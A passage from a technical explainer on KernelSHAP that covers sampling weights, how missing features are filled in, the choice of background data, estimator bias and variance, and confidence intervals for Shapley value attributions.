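Olsen and Jullum replace the count with its expected value, given that the program drew the coalition at least once. If p is the coalition's probability per draw and L is the number of draws, the expected count is Lp. The coalition appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L, so the expected count among samples that include it is

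Lp / (1 − (1 − p)^L)

The factor L is the same for all coalitions and drops out. When the program draws complementary pairs, L/2 draws each have a probability of 2p of hitting a given pair, and the weight becomes

p / (1 − (1 − 2p)^(L/2))

In both versions the weight is the kernel probability divided by the coalition's chance of being in the sample. This makes a coalition's expected influence proportional to its kernel weight, as required. Using the kernel probability alone would be wrong, because it ignores the coalitions that the sample missed. With ten features, a single-feature coalition has 70 times the kernel weight of a five-feature coalition. After 100 unpaired draws, a given five-feature coalition has less than a 3% chance of being in the sample, so each one in the sample represents about 36. After the correction, the single-feature coalition has only about 2.2 times the weight of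 a sampled five-feature coalition. In the loan game the correction gives all six coalitions equal weight, which restores the exact answer.

To test the weights, Olsen and Jullum computed v for every coalition in advance and measured how far estimates from a subset fell from the exact values. They used three models:

| Model | Features | Predictions explained | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on simulated data | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
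| Linear regression on simulated data | 20 | 250 | 150 |
| Random forest on red wine quality | 11 | 99 | 500 |

In the simulations, they also varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9. Their best method combined the corrected weights with listing the coalitions of extreme sizes and using complements at every size. For the same mean absolute error, it needed 50% to 95% fewer coalitions than plain sampling without complements, 25% to 50% fewer than plain sampling with complements, and 5% to 50% fewer than the SHAP library's scheme.

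The wine data show the effect of the weights alone. They have 11 features, an odd number, so the SHAP library pairs every coalition and differs from the best method only in using counts as weights. The corrected weights were clearly more accurate, especially with many coalitions. They reduced the mean absolute error to about 0.003 with 800 of the 2,048 coalitions and to 0.001 with 1,500. For comparison, the predictions differed from the average by 0.44 points, or 0.04 per feature.

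Listing the smallest and largest coalitions first added little accuracy once the weights were corrected, but it made sampling much faster. With 20 features, collecting all 1,048,576 coalitions took about 81 million paired random draws, compared with 2.3 million when the program listed whole sizes first. Accuracy also jumped whenever the budget became large enough to include all coalitions of another size. With ten features, this happened at 268 coalitions, when the budget could include sizes 2 and 8, so a budget just above such a threshold is better than one just below it.

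All three tests filled in missing features in a way that accounts for correlations, which the SHAP library's KernelSHAP does not do. The weights do not depend on how v is defined, so they should help in the library's version too, but Olsen and Jullum did not measure by how much. They also leave open whether other weights would do better.

### What other packages do

In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe an R package that, by default, samples each coalition together with its complement and uses the corrected weights. It can also include every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes, but this option is off by default. They write that the improved methods match the standard estimator with "only 5% to 50% of the coalitions". That range fits the comparison with unpaired sampling. Compared with the SHAP library, the methods saved 5% to 50% of the coalitions, so they still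 needed 50% to 95% of them.

When the other R package, *kernelshap*, samples, by default it includes every coalition of size 1 and d − 1, and also those of size 2 and d − 2 for models with up to 16 features. It samples the remaining coalitions in random pairs, in batches. The Python package shapiq lets the user set the budget and the probability of each coalition size. In an example from its documentation, the user requests 100 evaluations of a five-feature game, but shapiq runs only 32 because the game has only 32 coalitions.

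| Package | Coalitions evaluated by default | Complements by default |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (Python) | 2d + 2048, or all if there are fewer | Yes, except at size d/2 |
| kernelshap (R) | All up to 8 features, then batches of 2d until the estimates are stable | Yes |
| shapr (R) | All up to 5 features, then batches until the estimates are stable | Yes |
| shapiq (Python) | Set by the user | No |
| Captum (Python) | 25 | No |

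Captum's default of 25 samples is too small for most uses. The 25 include the empty and full coalitions, and they cannot determine the coefficients of more than 24 features. A small image has thousands of pixels, and Captum treats each one as a separate feature unless the user groups them. Its documentation recommends grouping pixels into a small number of patches, and the example there uses 200 samples for an input of 16 pixels.

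## What stands in for the features that are left out?

Three definitions of the value function v are in common use. They differ in the values they substitute for missing features, and this choice can make a feature's attribution positive, zero or negative for the same prediction.

### Three definitions of v(S)

From here on, x stands for the input to explain, not for a regression coefficient, and f for the model.

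| Value function | How it arrives at v(S) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Takes the missing values from one fixed row and runs f once |
| Marginal | Takes the missing values from each background row in turn and averages the outputs |
| Conditional | Averages the outputs over values that the missing features are likely to have, given the values in S |

Suppose a loan applicant's income is present and their savings are missing. The baseline version might combine that income with savings of zero. The marginal version combines it with the savings of every customer in the background data, regardless of their income. The conditional version uses only savings typical of people with a similar income. Many papers, including *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), call the marginal version "interventional".

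The name SHAP covers more than one way of filling in missing features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional expectation, then offer two simplifications. If the features are independent, the present values carry no information about the missing ones, so the marginal average gives the same result. If the model is also linear, the program can replace the missing features with their means and run the model once per coalition. KernelSHAP assumes independence by default, so, as Jullum and colleagues point out, it estimates a different function from the one in the definition. When features are correlated, the two functions generally disagree, no matter how many coalitions the program evaluates.

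### One prediction, three answers

The model f = x₁ · x₂ predicts 2 at the point (2, 1), and this prediction stays the same whatever values stand in for the features that are left out. Two features form only four coalitions, so all of them can be evaluated without sampling.

| Missing values come from | v(∅) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
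| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rows (0, 0) and (2, 2), averaged | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

x₂ gets credit for keeping the product from being zero when the baseline is 0. It gets no credit when the baseline is 1, because its value is also 1 and switching it on changes nothing. Its attribution is negative with the two background rows.

The last result is easier to understand one row at a time. The attributions are (1, 1) against (0, 0) alone and (0, −2) against (2, 2) alone, and their average is (0.5, −0.5). Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that marginal attributions are always the average, over the background rows, of the attributions that each row would give as a baseline. This follows from the linearity axiom, since the marginal game is an average of baseline games.

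The baseline (1, 1) is the mean of the two background rows, but it gives attributions of (1, 0) instead of (0.5, −0.5). Averaging the rows before running the model gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs if the model is linear, but this model is not.

### Unused features and unlikely rows

Merrick and Taly use a small hiring example to compare the definitions. Half of the applicants to a moving company are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women, none of whom are good at lifting. One model outputs 1 (hire) for every man and 0 for every woman. For a man who lifts well, the marginal version gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. The conditional version gives 0.05 to each, although the model does not use lifting, because every good lifter in this population is a man, so conditioning on lifting well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1.

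The main objection to conditional values is that they can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Marginal values always give such a feature zero, which is the main argument for using them. They also have a causal interpretation, which *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) credits to Janzing and colleagues. Under this interpretation, marginal values describe what happens to the output when someone sets the model's inputs, whatever those inputs would normally have been. Since they describe only the model, a high attribution for income doesn't show that a raise would make anyone a better borrower.

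One argument for conditional values is that marginal values can require running the model on unrealistic rows. In the multiplication example, both background rows have x₁ = x₂, but evaluating x₁ alone runs the model on (2, 0), which never appears in the data. With real customers, such a row might describe a 22-year-old who has spent 30 years in their current job. Jullum and colleagues argue that outputs for such rows have little practical relevance because the training data contained nothing like them. They add that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. Conditional values avoid these rows and measure how much information each feature carries about the prediction, whether or not the model uses that feature directly.

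Conditional Shapley values are harder to compute, because each coalition needs its own conditional distribution and nobody knows these distributions exactly. In the multiplication example, the only background row with x₁ = 2 is (2, 2), so v(x₁) would be 4. No row has x₂ = 1, so v(x₂) is undefined without an assumption about how the data behave between the observed points. The shapr package can either estimate the distribution of the missing features, draw values from it and average the model's outputs, or fit a regression that predicts the model's output from the present features alone. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models built for tabular data for the same task. All of these methods add estimation error that sampling more coalitions does not reduce.

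Papers disagree about which version is normal. The paper on tabular foundation models calls the conditional version standard, whereas *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) finds that the marginal one has become dominant. The marginal version does dominate in software, where Jullum and colleagues found that almost every package computes only marginal values.

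The marginal version is better for finding out which inputs a model uses, but its values still depend on the background population. Merrick and Taly's other model hires only men who lift well. It treats the two features identically, and the applicant is a man who lifts well, but the marginal attributions are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. Since 90% of the background applicants are men, replacing the applicant's sex with that of a background applicant rarely changes the input. A reader could wrongly conclude from the 0.05 that sex hardly matters to the model, even though it never hires women. With a single baseline of a woman who does not lift well, each feature gets 0.5.

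### Choosing what to compare with

Every attribution compares the input with something, and Merrick and Taly argue that the user should choose the comparison deliberately. If software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it missed an A−, so the useful references are the essays that got an A− rather than all essays submitted. Merrick and Taly call the resulting attribution a contrastive explanation.

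In one test, a five-feature model of loan defaults gave a high-income applicant a predicted risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval. The average risk is 0.14 when the reference group is all applicants and 0.05 when it is only accepted applicants.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
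| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts matter most in both columns. The last three features seem irrelevant when the comparison group is mostly other rejected applicants, but they help explain why this person did worse than the people who got loans. For a classifier, the equivalent is to draw the background rows from the class the user expected.

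A badly chosen reference can dominate the result. Merrick and Taly also drew reference values uniformly from each feature's range, for a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. Capital gains then received −0.79, almost the entire attribution. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data, but a uniform draw is almost never exactly zero. The person was therefore compared with an unrealistic population in which almost everyone had capital gains.

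Rows far from the input being explained can also affect its attributions, because the marginal average gives them the same weight as near ones. *VARSHAP* (2025) changed a group of distant data points, and one feature's attribution at the input went from positive to negative. This follows from the marginal definition, though the paper treats it as a flaw in SHAP. Someone who wants a local comparison can choose nearby rows as the background.

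### Images, text and time series

For images and text, a fixed baseline is common because a natural population of replacement pixels or words is hard to define. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as setting the count of a missing word to zero and replacing a missing patch of an image with an average of the neighbouring pixels.

An all-black baseline is less neutral than it looks, because black pixels in the input already equal it and so get an attribution of exactly zero. If the object is a black cat, the explanation omits the cat. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. However, a blurred patch keeps some information about what it replaces, so a "missing" feature has lost only its detail.

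The choice of background may matter less for time series. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found mostly small differences between a background of zeros and one of averages, and where the differences were large, the average did better. In preliminary tests, a set of random training samples did slightly better than either but required much more computation.

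Programs often encode a category such as occupation as several columns, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. If KernelSHAP treats each column as a separate feature, it will create inputs that describe people with two occupations or none. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, avoid this by switching the original feature on and off and letting the model's preprocessing create the columns.

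### The error that more coalitions cannot remove

Even when a program evaluates every coalition, a different sample of background rows gives different attributions. In the multiplication example, suppose half of a large population has the values (0, 0) and half has (2, 2), so that the population's attributions are (0.5, −0.5). If a program draws four background rows at random and evaluates all four coalitions, the attribution of x₂ is 1 − 3k/4, where k is the number of rows that are (2, 2). The attribution has the wrong sign when k is 0 or 1, which happens in 5 of 16 draws. With 100 rows, the sign is wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 draws.

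The size of the error follows from Merrick and Taly's averaging result. If the single-row attributions of a feature have standard deviation σ, their average over N random rows has a standard error of σ/√N, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 σ/√N to either side. Halving the error takes four times as many rows and model calls.

Their example is a model of hourly bicycle rentals that predicts 210 for a certain hour. With 100 background rows, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, so narrowing it to ±5 would take roughly 2,600 rows. The hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single-row comparisons, but its average was small because positive and negative values nearly cancelled.

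KernelSHAP can produce such an interval without extra model calls. For a fixed set of coalitions, and without the lasso, its coefficients are a linear function of the coalition values, so a program that stores the model's output for each background row can apply the same formula to each row and measure the spread of the results. The interval doesn't include the error from sampling coalitions, which needs a separate estimate.

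### How many rows are enough?

The SHAP documentation has long suggested 100 random rows, and when Merrick and Taly wrote, the official KernelSHAP code issued a warning if a user supplied more. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), an analysis of noise in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, cites a recommended range of 100 to 1,000 but found no improvement beyond 250 with SHAP's permutation algorithm. Since the error depends on σ, a number of rows that suits one model may be far too small for another.

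Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes, for a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. The variance of the attributions to age, summed over patients, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. This is slightly faster than the 1/N rule predicts. They also ranked the features by total importance over all patients and compared the rankings from different backgrounds, on scales where 1 means perfect agreement:

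| Background rows | Neighbouring features keep their order | Features stay in the same quarter of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle. Yuan and colleagues used DeepExplainer, SHAP's method for neural networks, on one dataset and one model, so their figures do not transfer directly to KernelSHAP. Their advice to measure computing time in a small trial run, then use as many rows as the available time allows, still applies.

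Hwang and colleagues tested KernelSHAP on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. They evaluated all 1,024 coalitions, so coalition sampling added no error. They explained each of 9,000 predictions five times, drawing a new random background of 100 rows each time. For a transformer network, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The set of top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600.

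These figures come from an unfavourable case. On two smaller datasets, the leading feature for the same type of network changed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons. The borrowers' attributions also moved little. Their average distance from the full-background result was at most 0.01 on a probability scale, so many of the changes in rank were probably between nearly tied features. Even so, such changes can alter the reasons given to a rejected applicant who receives only the top three.

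Two other datasets help separate the sources of error. For diabetes data with eight features, KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition, and the disagreement disappeared when the background was the whole training set of 313 rows. For credit data with 16 features, it could evaluate only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions, and the top three features for the neural networks still changed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons even when the background was all 790 training rows.

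### Summarising the background instead of sampling it

The SHAP library can also compress the background with k-means, which groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre, weighted by the group's size. This reduces the number of model calls and gives almost the same answer on every run, but it replaces varied rows with averages. Summarising the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2) as one group gives (1, 1), which changes the attributions from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, 0). The version that Hwang and colleagues used then rounds each coordinate to a value that occurs in the data, but the resulting row may still not match any customer's.

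On the borrower data, attributions computed with a k-means background were roughly three to eight times further from the full-background result than those computed with random rows. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-background top three in 89% of comparisons when k-means was used and 6% when random rows were used. The k-means runs give results similar to one another, but this stability is misleading because they estimate the values of a different game from the one defined by the full background.

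Kernel thinning is a better form of compression. It selects real rows so that, for a broad class of smooth functions, the average over the selected rows stays close to the average over the full data. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, call the approach "compress then explain". They prove that the error in v(S) is at most a measure of the gap between the selected rows and the full data, times a constant set by the model's largest output. Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second.

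In tests on four datasets, compressing the background data reduced KernelSHAP's mean absolute error by 38% to 40% compared with using the same number of random rows, and roughly halved the variation between repeats. Across a wider set of explanation methods, compression often matched the error of random sampling while using a half to a third as many rows.

The gain is less clear for rankings. Hwang and colleagues found that, for the transformer on the borrower data, the leading feature changed 32.0% of the time with thinning, compared with 42.9% without it, but thinning made such changes slightly more frequent on the two smaller datasets. For the decision tree, thinned rows reproduced the top three features from the full background less often than random rows did. Thinning takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but it does not replace repeated runs.

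### When unrealistic rows hide what a model does

Besides causing inaccuracy, mixed rows can hide discrimination. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate against real people and still receive explanations that make it look harmless. Many of the rows that LIME and SHAP create look unlike real data, and a model can behave differently on them. An explanation that depends largely on these rows may therefore reveal little about the decisions that affect people.

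A dishonest owner can also manipulate explanations through the choice of background, even when the model is ordinary. *RelShap* (2026) cites work by Laberge and colleagues in which a manipulated selection of background rows substantially distorts SHAP explanations. An owner who selects rows at random could also redraw the background until a protected characteristic drops out of the top three features. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that compression would reduce the scope for both kinds of manipulation.

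The usual reply to Slack and colleagues is to keep the created rows close to real data, as conditional values do. Sarpong and Commey note that this requires an extra model of the data, which itself needs checking. Conditional values can also produce a misleading explanation of their own. In the hiring example, they shift half of the credit from sex to lifting, even though the model hires every man and no women. *SHLIME* (2025) presents an alternative defence for both LIME and SHAP. An auditor who chooses the background rows can prevent a biased selection. But the attributions alone don't show whether the model treats artificial rows differently, so the auditor also has to look at its decisions on real rows.

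### What to disclose

Without the value function and the background data, a reader cannot tell what a reported Shapley value measures. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It is a proposal and not an established standard, but several items settle exactly the choices above. For a KernelSHAP explanation of a loan decision, the answers might look like this:

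| Checklist item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Predicted probability of default, not its log-odds |
| Features | Ten original columns, with each category kept as one feature |
| Reference data | 400 accepted applications, drawn at random from the training data |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Coalitions | All 1,024 |
| Randomness and uncertainty | Five backgrounds with listed seeds, and the range of each attribution |
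| Known problems | Income and debt ratio are correlated, so some mixed rows are unrealistic |

The remaining items cover which axioms hold, whether the attributions change when someone randomises the model or the data, and how the study measured the attributions' faithfulness or stability.

The background error is easy to overlook, even in one of Sarpong and Commey's own examples. They describe exact TreeSHAP values for a credit model, computed with 1,000 reference samples from the training data, as having "no sampling error". This is true for the game defined by those 1,000 rows. If the intended comparison is with the whole training set, the choice of rows adds an error that should be estimated and reported.

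Hwang and colleagues published the range of each attribution over five runs for one applicant whom a model gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. The attribution for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank ranged from 2nd to 11th among the 16 features. No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs.

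## Is the estimate biased, and how much does it vary from run to run?

Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same prediction, with the same background data, usually give different attributions because they draw different coalitions. The estimator is slightly biased, so averaging many runs removes almost all of the error but not quite all of it. This bias has been too small to matter in experiments so far. Nearly all of the error in a single run is variance, which halves when the number of coalitions doubles. An unbiased version exists, but it usually needs many times more coalitions for the same accuracy.

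The theory is simplest for plain sampling, which draws m coalitions independently with probabilities set by the Shapley kernel, keeps repeats and adds no complements.

### Consistent, but not quite unbiased

As m grows, the two sample averages in the KernelSHAP formula, the matrix Â and the vector b̂, approach their expectations, A and b. The formula returns the Shapley values when it uses A and b. Covert and Lee conclude that KernelSHAP is consistent whenever v is bounded.

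Bias is harder to analyse. Â and b̂ are each right on average, but the formula uses the inverse of Â, which generally isn't right on average. For example, a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 3 averages 2, but its reciprocal averages 2/3 instead of 1/2. The errors in Â and b̂ are also related, because both are computed from the same draws. Merrick and Taly asked whether KernelSHAP was biased, and Covert and Lee could answer only by experiment.

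Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that the estimator cannot be strictly unbiased. However large m is, the draws might fail to determine every coefficient, for example because they all hit the same coalition, and then there is no single estimate to average. This matters little in practice, because the chance of such a failure is negligible with a handful of features and a few hundred draws.

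When the estimates exist, they are right on average if no interaction involves more than two features. This is because a drawn coalition's average influence on the fit depends only on its size and is equal for sizes s and d − s. These two properties are enough for such a game, as they were with the R package's faulty weights.

Interactions among three features can bias the estimate. In the earlier four-feature game, which is worth 12 points only when A, B and C are all present, three draws determine the estimate in 47% of samples, because the efficiency constraint supplies a fourth equation. Over those samples, D's estimate averages −0.086 instead of 0. But its standard deviation is 6.7, so the bias accounts for less than 0.02% of its mean squared error.

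The bias also shrinks faster than the random error. Jullum and colleagues credit Williamson and Feng (2020) with showing that KernelSHAP is asymptotically unbiased. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a small penalty on the squared coefficients, which guarantees a unique solution. They then write the error as an average of m independent, mean-zero terms plus a remainder. All of the bias is in the remainder, whose mean square shrinks faster than 1/m.

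### Replacing the random matrix with its exact value

The matrix A doesn't depend on the model, so there is no need to estimate it. Its diagonal entries are the probability that a drawn coalition contains a given feature. This is always 1/2, because a coalition and its complement are equally likely and exactly one of them contains the feature. The other entries are the probability that a coalition contains two given features, which is the same for every pair. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, give a closed form that amounts to

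A_ij = 1/2 − 1/(2H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)

For three features this is 1/6, and for ten it is about 0.32.

Covert and Lee's "unbiased KernelSHAP" uses the exact A and estimates only b. The estimate is then a linear function of b̂, so it is right on average for any m. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the matrix algebra reduces to a weighted sum over the draws:

φ̄_i = Δ/d + (2H/m) · Σ a_i(S) · v(S)

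Here v is measured from v(∅), and Δ is again the total that the attributions must sum to. The weight a_i(S) is 1 − s/d if S contains i and −s/d if it does not. The estimator is a sampled version of the formula in the proof of the regression theorem. In the loan game, drawing AB (worth 20 points) adds 20/m to both A and B and subtracts 40/m from C. The adjustments from each draw always sum to zero, so the efficiency constraint continues to hold.

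This sum is the single-feature case of SHAP-IQ, a method for estimating interactions of any order. It needs only a running total for each feature, not a regression. Each evaluation updates every total, whereas Shapley sampling needs two evaluations to update one feature. Liu and colleagues identify the sum as a Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool in survey statistics that divides each observation by its probability of selection.

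Because the estimate is an average of independent terms plus a constant, the central limit theorem applies directly. For large m, √m · (φ̄ − φ) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

Σ = C · Cov(z v(z)) · Cᵀ, where C = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹**1** **1**ᵀA⁻¹ / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**)

and z is a randomly drawn coalition. With the closed form for A, C simplifies to 2H · (I − J/d), which subtracts the average over features and multiplies by 2H.

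Each attribution's variance therefore falls as 1/m. In the loan game, the variances are about 153/m for A, 197/m for B and 290/m for C. With 100 draws, the standard deviation for C is 1.7, which is larger than its Shapley value of 1.

### What removing the bias cost in the 2021 experiments

Covert and Lee first compared the two versions on one prediction from a census income dataset, running each 250 times. Variance accounted for most of the error in both. The original had virtually no bias and a much lower variance than the other version.

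They then explained 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs per prediction and 256 coalitions per run. These are the average squared bias and variance:

| Dataset | Unbiased version: squared bias | Unbiased version: variance | Original: squared bias | Original: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
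| German credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

The unbiased version appears to have more bias than the original because bias was measured with a finite number of runs. An average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of one run, and the unbiased version's values in the first column are almost exactly a hundredth of those in the second. The zeros for the original are rounded, so they only show that its squared bias was below 0.00005. That is small compared with a variance of 0.0007, but less clearly so compared with 0.0002.

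Another comparison asked how many coalitions each method would need to reach the same error. It covered 100 predictions per dataset, with 100 runs of 2,048 coalitions each, and added a dataset of breast cancer subtypes with 100 genes as features. The numbers are relative to the fastest method on each dataset:

| Method | Census | Bank | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
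| Unbiased, with complements | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Original | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Original, with complements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without complements, the unbiased version needed about 30 times as many coalitions as the original on the census data, 24 times on the bank data, 36 times on the cancer data and 1,269 times on the credit data. Covert and Lee calculated these figures from the variances and did not time the methods. Using the variances is reasonable when they make up nearly all of the error. They recommend the original for explaining predictions, though the unbiased version did slightly better in one test of SAGE, a method that attributes a model's overall performance to its features.

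### Why estimating a known matrix helps

It seems wasteful to estimate A from a sample when its exact value is available. The benefit comes from errors that cancel. Let e(S) = v(S) − φ(S) be the misfit of a coalition, the difference between its value and the sum of its members' Shapley values. Then

b̂ = Âφ + (1/m) · Σ z · e(z)

The original estimator multiplies b̂ by Â⁻¹, which turns Âφ back into φ for any sample, so only the misfits can cause an error. The unbiased version multiplies b̂ by A⁻¹ instead, so it also has an error from sampling, because A⁻¹Âφ differs from φ whenever the sample contains some features, or pairs of features, more often than expected.

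A linear model fits an additive game exactly, so original KernelSHAP recovers the game's Shapley values exactly once the draws determine the coefficients. For example, if the Shapley values are (12, 6, 1) and the draws are A, B and AC, original KernelSHAP returns those values, but the unbiased version returns (16.7, −2.3, 4.7). Feature A is in two of the three draws rather than the expected half, which inflates its total, and the unbiased formula does not correct for this.

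Liu and colleagues show that the same cancellation determines the variance in general. For large m, the original behaves like the unbiased sum with v(S) replaced by the misfit e(S). Its variance is therefore

Var(φ̂_i) ≈ (1/m) · E[ (2H · a_i(S) · e(S))² ]

Mayer and Wüthrich derived an equivalent covariance in matrix form and proved a central limit theorem for the original estimator, which confirmed the 1/m rate that Covert and Lee had only observed. They tested the formula on a four-feature game with an exponential value function, using 1,000 repetitions at each of five sample sizes. The predicted standard deviations closely matched the simulated ones even at the smallest size, 256 draws, and the bias was negligible.

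In the loan game, the formula gives a variance of 5/m for each feature, or 15/m in total. The unbiased version's total is 639/m, so it needs about 43 times as many draws for the same accuracy. Sampling random orders gives a total of 24/m, because one order has a total variance of 12 and takes two evaluations besides the empty and full coalitions.

Adding up the variances of all the features gives a simpler expression:

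total variance ≈ (2H/m) · Σ (average squared misfit among coalitions of size s)

where the sum runs over sizes 1 to d − 1. With ten features and a typical misfit of ε at every size, each attribution has a standard error of about 2.3ε/√m, or 0.07ε with 1,000 draws. KernelSHAP is therefore precise when an additive function describes the model's behaviour well, and needs more coalitions when interactions are strong.

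The variance of the unbiased version also depends on the zero point of v. Covert and Lee's formula leaves v(∅) in each sampled value and corrects for it afterwards, whereas Fumagalli and colleagues subtract it first. Both estimates are unbiased, but Fumagalli and colleagues warn that the variance grows with v(∅)² when v(∅) isn't subtracted first. If the scores in the loan game started from 100 points instead of 0, the total variance of Covert and Lee's version would rise from 639/m to about 71,000/m, while that of the original version would stay at 15/m.

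This probably explains much of the extreme result on the credit data. Adding complements cancels any constant offset exactly, and it reduced the unbiased version's requirement 41-fold on that dataset, compared with two- or threefold on the others. The 2021 comparison may therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of an unbiased estimator that subtracts v(∅) first. However, a large gap can remain even when v(∅) is zero, as it does in the loan game.

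### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The variance formula gives a standard error without further model calls. The program replaces the unknown misfits with the residuals of its regression and averages over the draws, as Mayer and Wüthrich suggest. In the loan game with 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval around C's value of 1 extends about 0.44 on either side and would usually exclude zero.

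These intervals are too narrow when m is not much larger than d, because a regression with few observations fits those observations too closely. In the earlier example that evaluated only A and B, the fit (10, 4, 5) was perfect, so the formula would give a standard error of zero, although the estimate for C is off by 4 points.

Judging whether one feature ranks above another requires the covariance of their errors as well as their separate intervals. The efficiency constraint makes the errors sum to zero, so if one attribution is too high, at least one other must be too low. In the loan game with 100 draws, the difference between the attributions of A and B has a standard error of 0.39. Treating their errors as independent would give 0.32.

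Batching and the bootstrap are other ways to estimate the variance. Covert and Lee divide the draws into batches, compute a separate estimate from each, and scale the variance between batches down to the full sample size. In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) tried this with 20 batches and occasionally got very inaccurate variances. Larger batches would help, because a small one may barely determine the coefficients. Goldwasser and Hooker also used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws m coalitions with replacement from those already evaluated and refits the regression. It needs more computing time but no new model calls.

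For their main results, Goldwasser and Hooker used a faster method that measures a different error. They estimated each v(S) from 10 random data points and calculated how the noise in these values affects the regression's estimates, holding the coalitions fixed. They argue that the choice of coalitions adds little variance because KernelSHAP has little bias, but an estimator with little bias can still vary a great deal from one set of coalitions to the next. In the loan game every v(S) is exact, so their method would give a variance of zero. It roughly agreed with the bootstrap in their tests, probably because 10 points per coalition left v(S) noisy.

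Formulas that assume independent draws can also overstate the error of software that avoids sampling the same coalition twice. If a program evaluates all six coalitions in the loan game, its answer is exact, but the formula above still gives each attribution a standard error of 0.9. The ordinary bootstrap can overstate the error in the same way.

Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, adapts the bootstrap to sampling without replacement. If a sampled coalition had probability π of being included, the number of times it appears in a resample should have mean 1 and variance 1 − π. A coalition that was certain to be included therefore appears exactly once in every resample and adds no uncertainty. Aanes tests two such bootstraps, an existing one and a new "symmetric" one. The new one did as well or better in two simulations,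 though both simulations used the same life-expectancy dataset.

None of these intervals includes the error from the choice of background rows, which has its own standard error, described earlier. The two errors are essentially uncorrelated, so a program can combine their standard errors by adding the squares.

### Correcting the estimate with a simpler model

A control variate reduces variance without evaluating more coalitions. The program uses the same random draws to estimate a second quantity whose true value is known. If that estimate is too high, the Shapley value estimate is probably too high as well, and the program can lower it.

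Goldwasser and Hooker's method, ControlSHAP, replaces the model with an approximation whose Shapley values have a formula. It runs the estimator on both, using the same coalitions, and computes

corrected φ̂_i = φ̂_i(model) − α · [ φ̂_i(approximation) − φ_i(approximation) ]

The best α is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the approximation's estimate. If the estimates have correlation ρ, this α multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.95 removes about 90% of the variance, as much as sampling ten times as many coalitions would. A correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%.

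For marginal Shapley values, the approximation is a second-order Taylor expansion, a quadratic function that matches the model's slopes and curvature at the input x. Its Shapley values are

φ_j = f_j · (x_j − μ_j) − ½ (x_j − μ_j) · Σ_k f_jk · (x_k − μ_k) − ½ Σ_k f_jk · σ_jk

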